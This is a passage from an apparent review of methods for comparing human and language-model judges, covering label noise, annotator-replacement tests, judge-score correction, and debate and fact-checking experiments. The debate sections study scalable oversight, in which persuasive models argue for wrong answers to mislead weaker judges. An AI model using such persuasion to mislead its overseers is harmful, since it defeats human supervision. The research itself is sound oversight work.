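It is less clear whether choosing models from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share substantially more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. But in Hossain and colleagues' test, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Perhaps the differences between companies matter less as their models become more accurate.

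A panel can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right and the best single model 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. (Someone who wants to use the best member has to find it first, which takes labelled cases.)

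A common design compares one person with the majority vote of several samples from a model. If the person and the model are each right 75% of the time and the samples err independently, the majority of five samples beats the person by 14.6 points through voting alone. Five equally accurate people with independent errors would gain just as much from voting. If the model always gets the same quarter of the cases wrong, voting gains nothing. To separate skill from the effect of voting, the experimenter also has to report a comparison of one sample with one person, or of five samples with five people. The section on fact-checking gives the gain that a panel of raters achieved in practice.

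### When the reference labels are wrong

When the reference labels are wrong on 5 of 100 cases, a perfect judge scores only 95%. Suppose another judge matches the wrong labels on three of those five cases and is right on the other 97. It scores 98%, so it ranks above the perfect judge.

For yes/no labels there is a simple formula. If the labels are wrong on a share *r* of the cases, the judge on a share *e*, and both on a share *s*, then

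measured score = 1 − *r* − *e* + 2*s*.

Mistakes in the labels do little harm if they are independent of the judge's mistakes. Then *s* is *r* × *e*, and the gap between any two judges is multiplied by 1 − 2*r*, so it shrinks by a tenth when *r* is 5% and doesn't change sign. The ranking can reverse only when one judge shares more of the labels' mistakes than the other. This is a real danger when the people who wrote the labels resemble the human judges in the test, or when a model helped to write them and a similar model is one of the judges.

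Label errors distort a judge's measured hit rate more when bad answers are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are bad, and the labels are wrong on 5% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones. The labels then mark 95 answers as bad, but only about half of those really are bad. A perfect judge would flag only that half, so its measured hit rate would be 50%.

Agreement with people cannot show that a model is better than those people. If one careful person's verdicts are the reference labels, that person scores 100%, and any error that the model catches but the person missed counts as a false alarm. The model can still outscore other people, but this shows only that it predicts the careful person's verdicts better than they do. To show that the model is right more often than they are, the experimenter needs labels from a better source than those people.

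Even when the labels are correct, judges with the same percentage agreement can differ greatly. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct. One judge approves everything, while another wrongly rejects five correct answers and wrongly approves five incorrect ones. Both agree with the labels 90% of the time, but the first judge's verdicts would put the system's accuracy at 100% and the second's at 90%, the correct figure. Scott's π, which measures agreement beyond that expected by chance, is −0.05 for the first judge and 0.44 for the second.

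In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had judges mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions, an easy task on which people agreed almost perfectly. Some judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers still gave a model an overall score more than ten points away from the human score. When Scott's π, which corrects agreement for chance, was above 0.8, the difference was at most five points. A crude rule that checks whether the reference answer appears in the response had a π of only 0.64, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did because its mistakes were much the same for every model. Developers who only want to know which system is better can tolerate a bias that applies equally to all of them.

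### The Alternative Annotator Test

Often the only labels available to a researcher are the verdicts of a few people who disagree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether a model can replace one of them.

1. At least three people label a sample of 50 to 100 items, and the model labels the same items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher works out what share of the remaining people agree with the model, and what share agree with the person set aside.
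3. The researcher counts how often the model does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus a margin, ε. The margin is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects the results for the number of tests.
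6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The margin is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.2 for experts, on the reasoning that replacing an expert saves more money. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, giving them instructions but no examples. Two of the models could not process the images in two of the datasets.

| Dataset and task | People | Models that passed |
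|---|---|---|
| WAX: how two words are related | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen: emotional support from chatbots | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench: which of two chatbot conversations is better | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Framing: how articles present climate change | 4 skilled workers | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A: opinions in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval: quality of machine-written summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
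| 10K Prompts: quality of prompts | 13 skilled workers | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S: star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion: features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled workers | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram: descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

At least one model passed on eight of the ten datasets. With four worked examples in the prompt, some models also passed on SummEval, leaving MT-Bench as the only dataset on which none did. Models passed in 14 of 22 attempts against crowd workers but in only 2 of 18 against experts, even though the experts' margin was the most generous. The tasks differed too, so the type of annotator may not explain the whole gap, but a claim that "models can replace human annotators" clearly depends on which humans. All three expert datasets involved judging a model's output, the use that matters most here. The failures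 on MT-Bench are weaker evidence than they look, because each conversation had only about two human verdicts, so with one person set aside, the model had to match a single remaining opinion.

Passing is a modest achievement, because with a margin of 0.2, a model that does at least as well as an expert on 70% of items can pass even if the expert does at least as well as the model on 85%. In Calderon and colleagues' analysis of four models, the models failed on every dataset except CEBaB-S when the margin was below 0.05, and passed on almost every dataset when it was above 0.3.

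The test also measures only how close a judge is to the group. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the highest-scoring judge possible is one that copies the people's majority vote. A model with better judgment than all of them would score lower when it disagreed with the majority. For studies that claim a model outperforms people, they recommend labels from a better source and a margin of zero.

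On SummEval, the small model Mistral-v3 had the highest average score even though its ratings correlated only weakly with the human ones (0.12). For one of the four qualities, factual consistency, people had given the top mark 89% of the time, and Mistral was the only model that gave it nearly as often. It therefore benefited in the same way as the rule that approves everything. Calderon and colleagues suggest testing each quality separately and giving more weight to the rarer labels.

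A later version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), removes the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement among the three falls. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 35% of the 201 combinations tested passed, or 47% when each model used its best style of prompt.

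One of their datasets, of everyday images, has known correct labels, so they could check whether the test picks the right models. The average person was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, though people rarely all mislabel the same picture of a cat or a lorry. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by the people and the model limits every test of this kind. They also found that poor human labels can make a poor model look acceptable. The permitted loss grows with human disagreement, so a model answering at random begins to pass when people agree with each other little more than chance would predict.

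### Correcting a model judge's scores

Developers often want to know what share of a system's answers are bad, and do not need a verdict on each one. For that purpose they can correct a judge's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. A judge flags bad answers at its hit rate *H* and good ones at its false-alarm rate *F*, so the share it flags is *bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*. Solving for the base rate gives

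*b* = (share flagged − *F*) / (*H* − *F*).

The model in the first section's table flagged 16% of the answers, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The formula gives 0.11/0.55, or 20%, which is the true share.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978. They consider a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overrates any system whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates any above that. A system that is right 50% of the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, so their uncorrected scores would differ by 24 points when their true accuracies differ by 40.

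The developer has to estimate the judge's two error rates from cases that people have labelled, and uncertainty in those rates makes the estimate of the system's accuracy less certain. For example, Lee and colleagues' judge might grade a system that is right half the time. If people had labelled 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy would be about 18 percentage points wide, however many unlabelled answers the judge graded.

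This gets worse as the judge gets weaker, because the formula divides by *H* − *F*. Lee and colleagues show that a developer can measure the error rates once and reuse them for every system if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing them can fail badly otherwise. In a test with biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had an *H* − *F* of 0.38 on answers from one model and only 0.09 on answers from another. With shared error rates in that subject, the correction could rank the less accurate of the two models higher with high confidence.

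Fiedler recommends labeling some answers from each system and checking that *H* − *F* is large and similar for all of them. This gives up part of the saving that made the correction attractive, but it seems worthwhile because the comparison might otherwise rank the systems in the wrong order. The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct, and it doesn't identify *which* answers are bad, so it doesn't help with monitoring.

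### Cases and judges are both samples

When two judges assess the same cases, only the cases on which exactly one of them is right help show which is better, so a paired test such as McNemar's uses only those. In the first section's table, the model made 12 mistakes and the person 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about two cases, so the model alone would be right on about 18 and the person alone on about 10. Two equally good judges would produce a split at least that uneven by chance about 18% of the time. The table allows at most eight shared mistakes, which would leave a split of 12 to 4 and a probability of about 8%. The eight-point lead is not significant at the usual 5% level either way, but the experimenter needs the case-by-case verdicts to calculate how strong the evidence is.

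When a panel of ten models judges 100 cases, it is also a mistake to treat the 1,000 votes as independent observations. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that does this with one that counts each case once. In one example, the same 1,000 votes gave a significant result in the first test (z = 2.03) but not in the second (z = 1.52). The tests disagreed in this way in up to 28% of their comparisons, depending on the subject.

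Counting each case once still treats the judges as fixed. A study that hires four raters usually wants to say something about raters in general, and another four might have done better or worse. Statisticians allow for this with a random-effects model, in which the chance of a correct verdict depends partly on the judge and partly on the case, and both are random draws from a larger population. If *J* raters each judge the same *n* cases, the variance of their average accuracy is roughly

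(variance between raters)/*J* + (variance between cases)/*n* + (remaining variance)/(*J* × *n*).

Adding cases shrinks the last two terms but not the first. If raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of eight points, the first term alone gives four raters a standard error of four points, however many cases they judge. A 95% interval adjusted for such a small group then extends almost 13 points either way. The CheXNet comparison in the previous section, which used four radiologists, had this problem. When both sides judge the same cases, much of the variation between cases cancels out of the difference, so the choice of raters matters relatively more.

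Whether the model is also a sample depends on the claim. A developer who will use one particular model with one particular prompt can treat both as fixed. Someone who tests one model and writes that "models judge better than people" has a sample of one model, however many times they run it. Kohli notes that the study's confidence intervals cover only the choice of cases. They therefore exclude variation from the prompt, which alone moved the nine-model panel's accuracy between 69.2% and 72.9%.

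## Debate experiments with human and model judges

In a debate experiment, two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge decides which answer is right. A few research groups have given the same questions to human and model judges. In the best-known experiment, from 2024, humans scored 12 points higher than models. In later experiments, the two tied or models scored far higher, but those experiments also differed from the 2024 one in the people they hired, the models they used and what the judges knew beforehand.

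### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. If so, a judge who cannot answer a question alone may still be able to tell which debater is right.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The experimenter assigns the answer, and half the time it is the wrong one, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. That makes consultancy fairly easy to beat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a fairer version, which does not force the consultant to defend falsehoods. (A consultant that chooses its own side is usually right, and judges may defer to it, a problem for the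 section on hybrid judges.)

Most of these experiments give the judge two answers, exactly one of which is correct. Because the judge must choose one, its threshold for accepting an answer hardly matters. Accuracy therefore measures how well the judge distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, much as the AUC does. A judge can still favour whichever answer comes first, so experimenters vary the order.

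### Hidden stories and verified quotes

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The debaters could read the story and the judge could not. Each question had two answer choices, the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers had rated the best distractor.

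A judge who cannot see the story has no way to recognise an invented plot, so the researchers gave the debaters a quotation tool. A program compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified if the words matched. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Consultants could use 300 words, so that neither protocol gave the judge more to read.

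Both debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each argument, the debater wrote 16 versions, and another copy of the model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one.

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 human judges through the annotation company Pareto and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, each person judged 24 easier questions and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second week, each judged 24 hard questions without feedback. The researchers then cut the group to 21 by removing the people who agreed least with the other judges and those whose written explanations were poor. They did not select on accuracy, because they wanted a method that would work where nobody has the answers.

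The remaining 21 completed a calibration exercise and took part in seven trial experiments over five weeks. By the start of the test phase, they had judged an average of about 160 transcripts each. The test phase used 47 new questions and produced 953 judgments, divided among debate and consultancy, with and without letting the judge ask questions.

| Judge | No debate | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
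|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

### Where the 12-point lead came from

Debate raised both scores by 28 points, to 88% for people and 76% for models. People were also 12 points ahead when judges had read only the question and the two answers, so their higher score after reading debates does not show that they are better at judging debates.

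The gain can also be measured as the share of errors removed. Debate cut people's error rate from 40% to 12%, a 70% reduction, and the model's from 52% to 24%, a 54% reduction. By that measure, people gained more from the debates, although they started with fewer errors.

The size of the gap between human and model accuracy without debate is uncertain, because the two were tested on different questions. GPT-4-Turbo judged the 47 test questions under every condition. People remember stories, so Khan and colleagues took the human baseline from a separate set of 24 questions, with 480 judgments. Accuracy without the story depends on how easy each question is to guess. If that varied between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error would be about five points for the human baseline, however many people answered, and about seven for the model's. The standard error of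 the gap would be almost nine points. People and the model may well have been equally accurate without debate, in which case debate helped people more.

There is stronger evidence for the gap between human and model judges *with* debate, since both judged the same 47 questions. The gap's standard error is still six or seven points, nearly all of it from the model's results, but other results support the gap. In the trial experiments, people who read debates without asking questions were right between 86% and 92% of the time. On a larger set of 400 questions, a majority vote raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by four points and removed 19% of its errors, which implies that a single verdict was right about 79% of the time.

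The human judges had the advantage of practice. They were also selected for agreement with other judges, which came close to selecting for accuracy, because Khan and colleagues later found that the two measures ranked people in much the same order. GPT-4-Turbo judged the main test without worked examples. In a separate experiment, four examples raised its accuracy by six points, half the humans' lead over the model.

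Other choices helped the model judge, GPT-4-Turbo. It was the strongest of the four models that the researchers tried as judges, and they had refined its instructions over several rounds. A copy of GPT-4-Turbo also picked the debaters' arguments, choosing the ones it found most persuasive, and the judge was less accurate when a different model picked them. The researchers used only questions that fewer than half of the human readers had answered correctly after 45 seconds with the story. This selects for questions that mislead hurried people, and models may be misled by different things.

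The model judged every debate twice, once with the debaters in each order, and the researchers averaged the two results. A judge that always preferred the first answer would therefore score 50%. Swapping the order keeps a preference for one position from distorting the score but does little to raise the score, so the second judgment did not amount to a second attempt.

Human judges also keep their lead when judgments are pooled in panels. Pooling three votes from GPT-4-Turbo brought its score to about 83%, and further votes added nothing. Pooling the judgments of up to six people, giving more weight to the more confident ones, raised the human score from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each person read a newly generated debate, so some of this gain may come from making up for debates in which the honest side argued badly, rather than from better judging.

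Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge had misjudged. In 67% of them, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, and in 25%, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. A debate could have both problems. A debate score therefore measures the debaters as well as the judge, and even a perfect judge would have misjudged some of these debates.

### Underconfident people and an overconfident model

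People in the test phase stated how likely each answer was to be correct, in steps of five points up to 95%, and could not choose 50%. They were underconfident. When Khan and colleagues discarded every judgment below 75% confidence, 65% of the judgments remained, and 94% of those were correct. For the overall accuracy to be 88%, the discarded judgments must have been correct about 77% of the time, although people had given them 55% to 70% confidence.

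GPT-4-Turbo erred in the other direction, assigning consistently too high a probability to its answers on the transcripts that people had read. In a quarter of the cases where swapping the debaters reversed its verdict, it assigned more than 98% probability to both verdicts. A hybrid that followed the more confident judge would have followed the model too often.

The human judges' underconfidence may not be typical, because they had trained in calibration and the scale did not let them express certainty. Untrained judges in the later experiments did not show the same caution.

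### Models as stand-ins for human judges

Experiments with people are slow, so many researchers use a weaker model in place of the human judge. The largest early example is *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models judged, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The nine tasks had 128 questions each and covered reading, mathematics, logic, science and images. The study needed about five million model calls, a scale that would be hard to reach with people.

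Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task. They also compared it with a harder baseline, in which the judge answers the question directly. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate beat direct answering but did not beat giving the judge the text. On the other tasks, where the judge and debaters had the same information, debate gave a small advantage or none to judges somewhat weaker than the debaters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most of the field's positive results come from tests that withhold the reference material from the judge.

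Drawing conclusions about human supervision from model judges requires assuming that people would respond to debate as the models do. The model need not be as accurate as a person, but a protocol that helps the model should help people by a similar amount, and the same arguments should mislead both. The relationship between a weak model and a strong one must also roughly match the relationship between a person and a future AI system.

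Khan and colleagues had people and GPT-4-Turbo judge the same questions, which allows a partial check of whether a model judge's results predict people's. Both did better with debate than with consultancy, so the model's results would have correctly predicted that debate works better for people. They would have exaggerated the margin, which was 22 points for the model and 10 for people. The two kinds of judge also differed in what persuaded them. Model judges rated one of two weaker debaters far above the other, but people were about equally accurate when judging debates by either.

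Using a model in place of a human judge could also make debate look worse than it is. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models are unused to weighing two opposed arguments because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly. They suggest training models to judge debates and running studies with human judges for comparison.

### Debates about code

Safety researchers worry about judges who understand less than the debaters, but hiding a story from judges only gives them less information. A group at New York University tried to create a gap in understanding by asking people who could not program to judge debates about code. The judge saw a function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the function would produce. One model argued for each output, and the judge could search the web.

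The group ran two pilots. In each pilot, five people who had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments each judged two debates and two consultancies, for a total of ten debates and ten consultancies. The questions in the first pilot were fairly easy, and GPT-4-Turbo could not argue competently for the wrong output. The second pilot used harder problems and Claude 3 Opus, which made too many mistakes arguing either side. The group then dropped the project in that form.

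They did not count this as evidence against debate. Judges did well even in consultancy, where a lone dishonest model ought to fool someone who cannot read code. Because the models could not fool them, the test did not recreate the situation it was meant to study, and a high score in debate would have proved little. Likewise, a comparison of human and model judges cannot show which are better if the wrong side argues so badly that every judge scores well. Ten debates would be too few in any case, since a score of 80% would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

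The judges hardly used the search engine, visiting fewer than one site per question on average. An experimenter who wants to equalise tools therefore has to record how much judges use them, as well as whether they have access.

### Rating debate speeches

Some studies ask judges to rate how well a speaker argues, and there are no correct answers to check these ratings against. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 speeches on a scale from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already rated each speech for an earlier project. The researchers took pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one member of each pair with a model, and checked whether agreement rose or fell.

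Several models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and Qwen-2.5-72B agreed with people better than they agreed with one another. As with the Alternative Annotator Test, this makes Qwen a more typical rater than the average person, but not necessarily a better judge of speeches.

Even models that ranked the speeches much as people did gave lower scores. Qwen rated speeches by human experts about 4, as people did, but rated speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. A developer who passed every speech rated 3 or higher would get very different results from human and model judges.

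Sternlicht and colleagues then asked five of the strongest model judges to rate new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five preferred them to the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches. The models' agreement with people on the old speeches is weak support for this verdict, because the models' scores had differed most from people's scores when the speeches were machine-written.

### Judges with prior beliefs

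Khan and colleagues chose obscure stories so that nobody would have an opinion in advance, but real judges often have one. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, selected 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, from 650 candidates. These participants judged whether claims about the disease were true or false, questioned two GPT-4o debaters that had access to reference sources, and then judged again.

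Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it little, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Given the same claims, GPT-4o scored 69.8% after debate and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B scored 70.7%, so people no longer outperformed model judges. However, these people had been chosen for their beliefs, did not have weeks of practice, and judged only a few debates each.

The paper's summary emphasises the 78.5% that GPT-4o scored when given a persona with the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the participants. Rahman and colleagues conclude that such judges supervise more reliably than people. But the debaters also knew the persona and could adapt to it, which they could not do with the human judges. When the debaters did not know the persona, which is the closer comparison, the model scored 77.3%. That is still clearly higher than people scored, but it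 is one of four model set-ups, and the two without personas only tied with people. It isn't obvious why imitating a layperson should make a model more accurate, so the result needs repeating on new claims.

The human and model judges were also equally accurate but made different mistakes. Without a persona, the model judge reached the same verdict as the person in 68% of debates. If both are right about 70% of the time, the model is right and the person wrong in about 16% of debates, and the reverse is true in another 16%. This weakens the case for using a model in place of a person, though two people might disagree just as often.

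Rahman and colleagues' judges were overconfident. Their Brier score after debate was 0.231, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and after consultancy it was 0.335, which is worse.

### Large gains and low scores

For the most recent comparison, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. One statement in each pair was true. Judges picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. The debaters had no hidden text and no quotation tool, so a debater could deny that airlines had ever flown a supersonic plane.

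About 690 people took part through the recruitment site Prolific. The researchers kept 507 of them. They removed people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed others at random to balance the numbers with correct and incorrect beliefs about the topic. Each person judged one debate or consultancy and was not allowed to look anything up. In the main debate condition, 92 people went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Another 232 people read the same kind of debate before a group discussion. When they are included, the rise is from about 48% to 59%. This smaller gain is the better estimate, because the main group probably started low partly by chance.

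| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change in number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, main condition | 41.3% | 57.6% | −28% |
| People, all who read a debate | 48.5% | 58.6% | −20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | −37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | −43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | +6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | +43% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | +90% |

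After debate, the five large models scored between 79% and 96%, while people scored below 60%. Groups of three people, with votes weighted by confidence, reached only 65%. The paper's title might suggest that people are the better judges, because it is about gains. Gains are also hard to compare, because a judge that starts at 93% can gain at most seven points. Debate reduced errors by a larger share for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash than for people, although the evidence for Gemini is weak because it made only 14 errors before debate and 8 after.

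The models' high scores mostly reflect prior knowledge of the topics. Their training data very likely included facts about supersonic airliners, while the topics were chosen to be unfamiliar to people. This makes the comparison unfair to people as a test of who judges arguments better, but a developer choosing a judge should still count knowledge as an advantage.

Carro and colleagues tried to remove the advantage by instructing models to hold a correct or incorrect belief about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. After debate, accuracy rose by ten points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for GPT-4o, and changed by less than two for the other three models. Among people who started with an incorrect belief in the main condition, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8% when it was assigned an incorrect belief. But the researchers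 had told the models both to stay in character and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. They acknowledge that a model that kept its answer may only have been staying in character.

These results also show that replacing human judges with a model can be misleading. A researcher who used GPT-5.2 instead of people would have concluded that debate helps, while one who used Claude Sonnet 4 would probably have concluded that it does harm.

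People's confidence was much less informative in Carro and colleagues' experiment than in Khan and colleagues' earlier one. When people reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% of their judgments were correct, compared with 94% at the same cutoff in the earlier experiment. The scales differ, since Carro and colleagues asked how confident people felt rather than for a probability. Even so, a routing rule tuned on trained judges would work badly with people like these.

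Debate also helped human judges less in the two later tests, which didn't hide a story from them. It removed about a fifth of their errors in each, compared with 70% in Khan and colleagues' test. Verified quotations, practised judges and the hidden story could each explain part of that difference, and no experiment has separated their effects.

No one appears to have repeated the 2024 comparison with hidden stories, practised human judges and a current model. The humans in that comparison outperformed a November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo. Later experiments give good reason to doubt that humans would still lead, but they changed the people and the task as well as the model, so we cannot tell from them how much of the reversal comes from better judging by models.

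## Fact-checking experiments: models against crowd workers and trained raters

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that AI systems "can achieve superhuman rating performance" at checking facts. Unlike most of the judges in the debate experiments, their system, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), could look things up. It uses a language model to split a long answer into individual facts, sends queries about each one to Google Search, and decides whether the results support it. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, SAFE's verdicts matched those of crowd workers on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76. SAFE also cost about one-twentieth as much as the crowd workers.

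Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who often criticises inflated claims, objected to the word "superhuman". He suggested that it might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", and compared it to calling the chess software of 1985 superhuman. His objection is reasonable, but SAFE did beat these crowd workers by a wide margin.

### What a check of the disagreements shows

As in a paired test, only the disagreements affect which judge is more accurate. SAFE and the crowd workers disagreed on 28% of the facts. If SAFE was right on 76% of those and the crowd workers on at most 24%, SAFE's accuracy was higher by at least 28% × (0.76 − 0.24), or about 14.6 percentage points. The crowd workers' share could be below 24% because SAFE has a third label, "irrelevant", so both sides could be wrong. Since the researchers examined only 100 disagreements, the true lead could plausibly be from 10 to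 19 points.

This check doesn't measure how accurate either judge is. If both were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was 93% accurate and the crowd workers 79%. If both were wrong on a tenth of the facts they agreed about, those figures fall to 86% and 72%. When SAFE and a crowd worker both trust the same mistaken web page, the person who reviews the disagreements never sees their error. That reviewer may also lean towards the model after reading its reasons beside a crowd worker's bare "not supported".

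Checking only the disagreements is more misleading when researchers use it to correct a model's own score. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested their fact-checking agent DeepFact-Eval on SciFact, an older set of scientific claims. The agent matched the labels on 159 of 188 claims, or 84.6%. Experts then re-examined the 29 disagreements and attributed about 19 to problems with the benchmark, such as labels the cited evidence did not support. That raised the agent's estimated accuracy to 94.7%. The same procedure raised its score on Factcheck-Bench from 82% to 93%.

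Because nobody re-examined the 159 agreements, the procedure could only raise the score. If 5% of those labels were also wrong, the agent would have repeated eight of the benchmark's mistakes, and its accuracy would be about 90%. A fairer audit would also re-examine a random sample of the agreements.

### A weak crowd flatters the model

Marcus's objection concerns which people the models are compared with, and *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives an example of how much that choice matters. In that study, 165 American crowd workers labelled 20 texts that language models and another group of human annotators had also labelled. The models agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with the annotators less. A researcher who hired only the crowd workers would have reported that the models were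 better than people, while one who compared the models with the annotators would have reported a tie. Twenty texts is a small sample, but the same caution applies to *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), in which crowds of simulated raters classified statements as true or false better than human crowds did. That result is a reason to prefer simulated crowds to human ones, but it is weak evidence about how simulated crowds compare with fact-checkers.

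The facts matter as well as the people. Huang and colleagues ran SAFE, with GPT-4.1 as its language model, on 621 sentences from research reports written by AI systems. It scored 55.9%, slightly worse than a rule that approved every sentence, which would have scored about 60%. SAFE passed only 41% of the sentences that the benchmark counts as supported. It relies on short extracts from search results, and the evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a whole paper. When a search comes up empty, checkers of this kind tend to answer "unsupported". (Experts had revised the benchmark's labels after reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments, so the labels may favour that system over SAFE.)

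### The DeepMind experiment

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from a second Google DeepMind team, is mainly about finding good ways to combine people and models, and the section on hybrid judges covers those results. But the team also had people and a model check the same sentences separately, and repeated the human part after the raters had gained experience. This comparison allows a much closer look at the human raters.

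The test had 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence said that certain nutrients "act as fertilizers for algae". Three raters with special training in fact-checking marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the reference label. The researchers dropped any sentence that any of the three thought needed no checking.

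The model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 on average. They took the majority verdict as the model's answer.

The human raters were 475 people recruited through the website Prolific, which also supplied judges for one of the debate experiments. The researchers had screened the pool for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. After a short tutorial and a quiz, people rated about 25 sentences an hour, or less than two and a half minutes each, including any web searches.

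The researchers trained the model on demonstrations by skilled raters who had worked through a long tutorial on the difficult cases and were far better prepared than the Prolific participants. These raters did not write the reference labels, but both they and the raters who did had learned to check facts for this kind of work. Part of the model's lead over the Prolific participants may therefore be an advantage that any well-trained checker would have. Comparing the model with a fourth trained rater, whose verdicts played no part in the labels, would have helped to settle this.

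### Four human scores against one model

The model matched the reference labels on 87.7% of the sentences. The size of its lead over humans depends on which human score it is compared with.

| Human judge | Ratings per sentence used for each verdict | Accuracy | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, first wave | 1 | 75.1% | 12.6 points |
| Panel, first wave | 5.5 on average | 80.6% | 7.1 points |
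| One practised person | 1 | 82.7% | 5.0 points |
| Panel of practised people | 3.6 on average | 85.8% | 1.9 points |

The 12.6-point lead comes from comparing the majority vote of about 33 model samples with the judgment of a single person. A fair comparison of individuals would need the model's accuracy on a single sample, which is missing. Without that figure, it is fairer to compare the model's majority vote with the human panels, although 33 samples still far outnumber the four or five people on a panel.

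Voting helped people much less than it would have if their mistakes had been independent, evidently because some sentences misled most of the people who read them. The first panel gained 5.5 points, while the earlier calculation for five independent raters gives a gain of nearly 15. Three independent raters, each 82.7% accurate, would reach 92% by voting, but the practised panel gained only about a third of that improvement.

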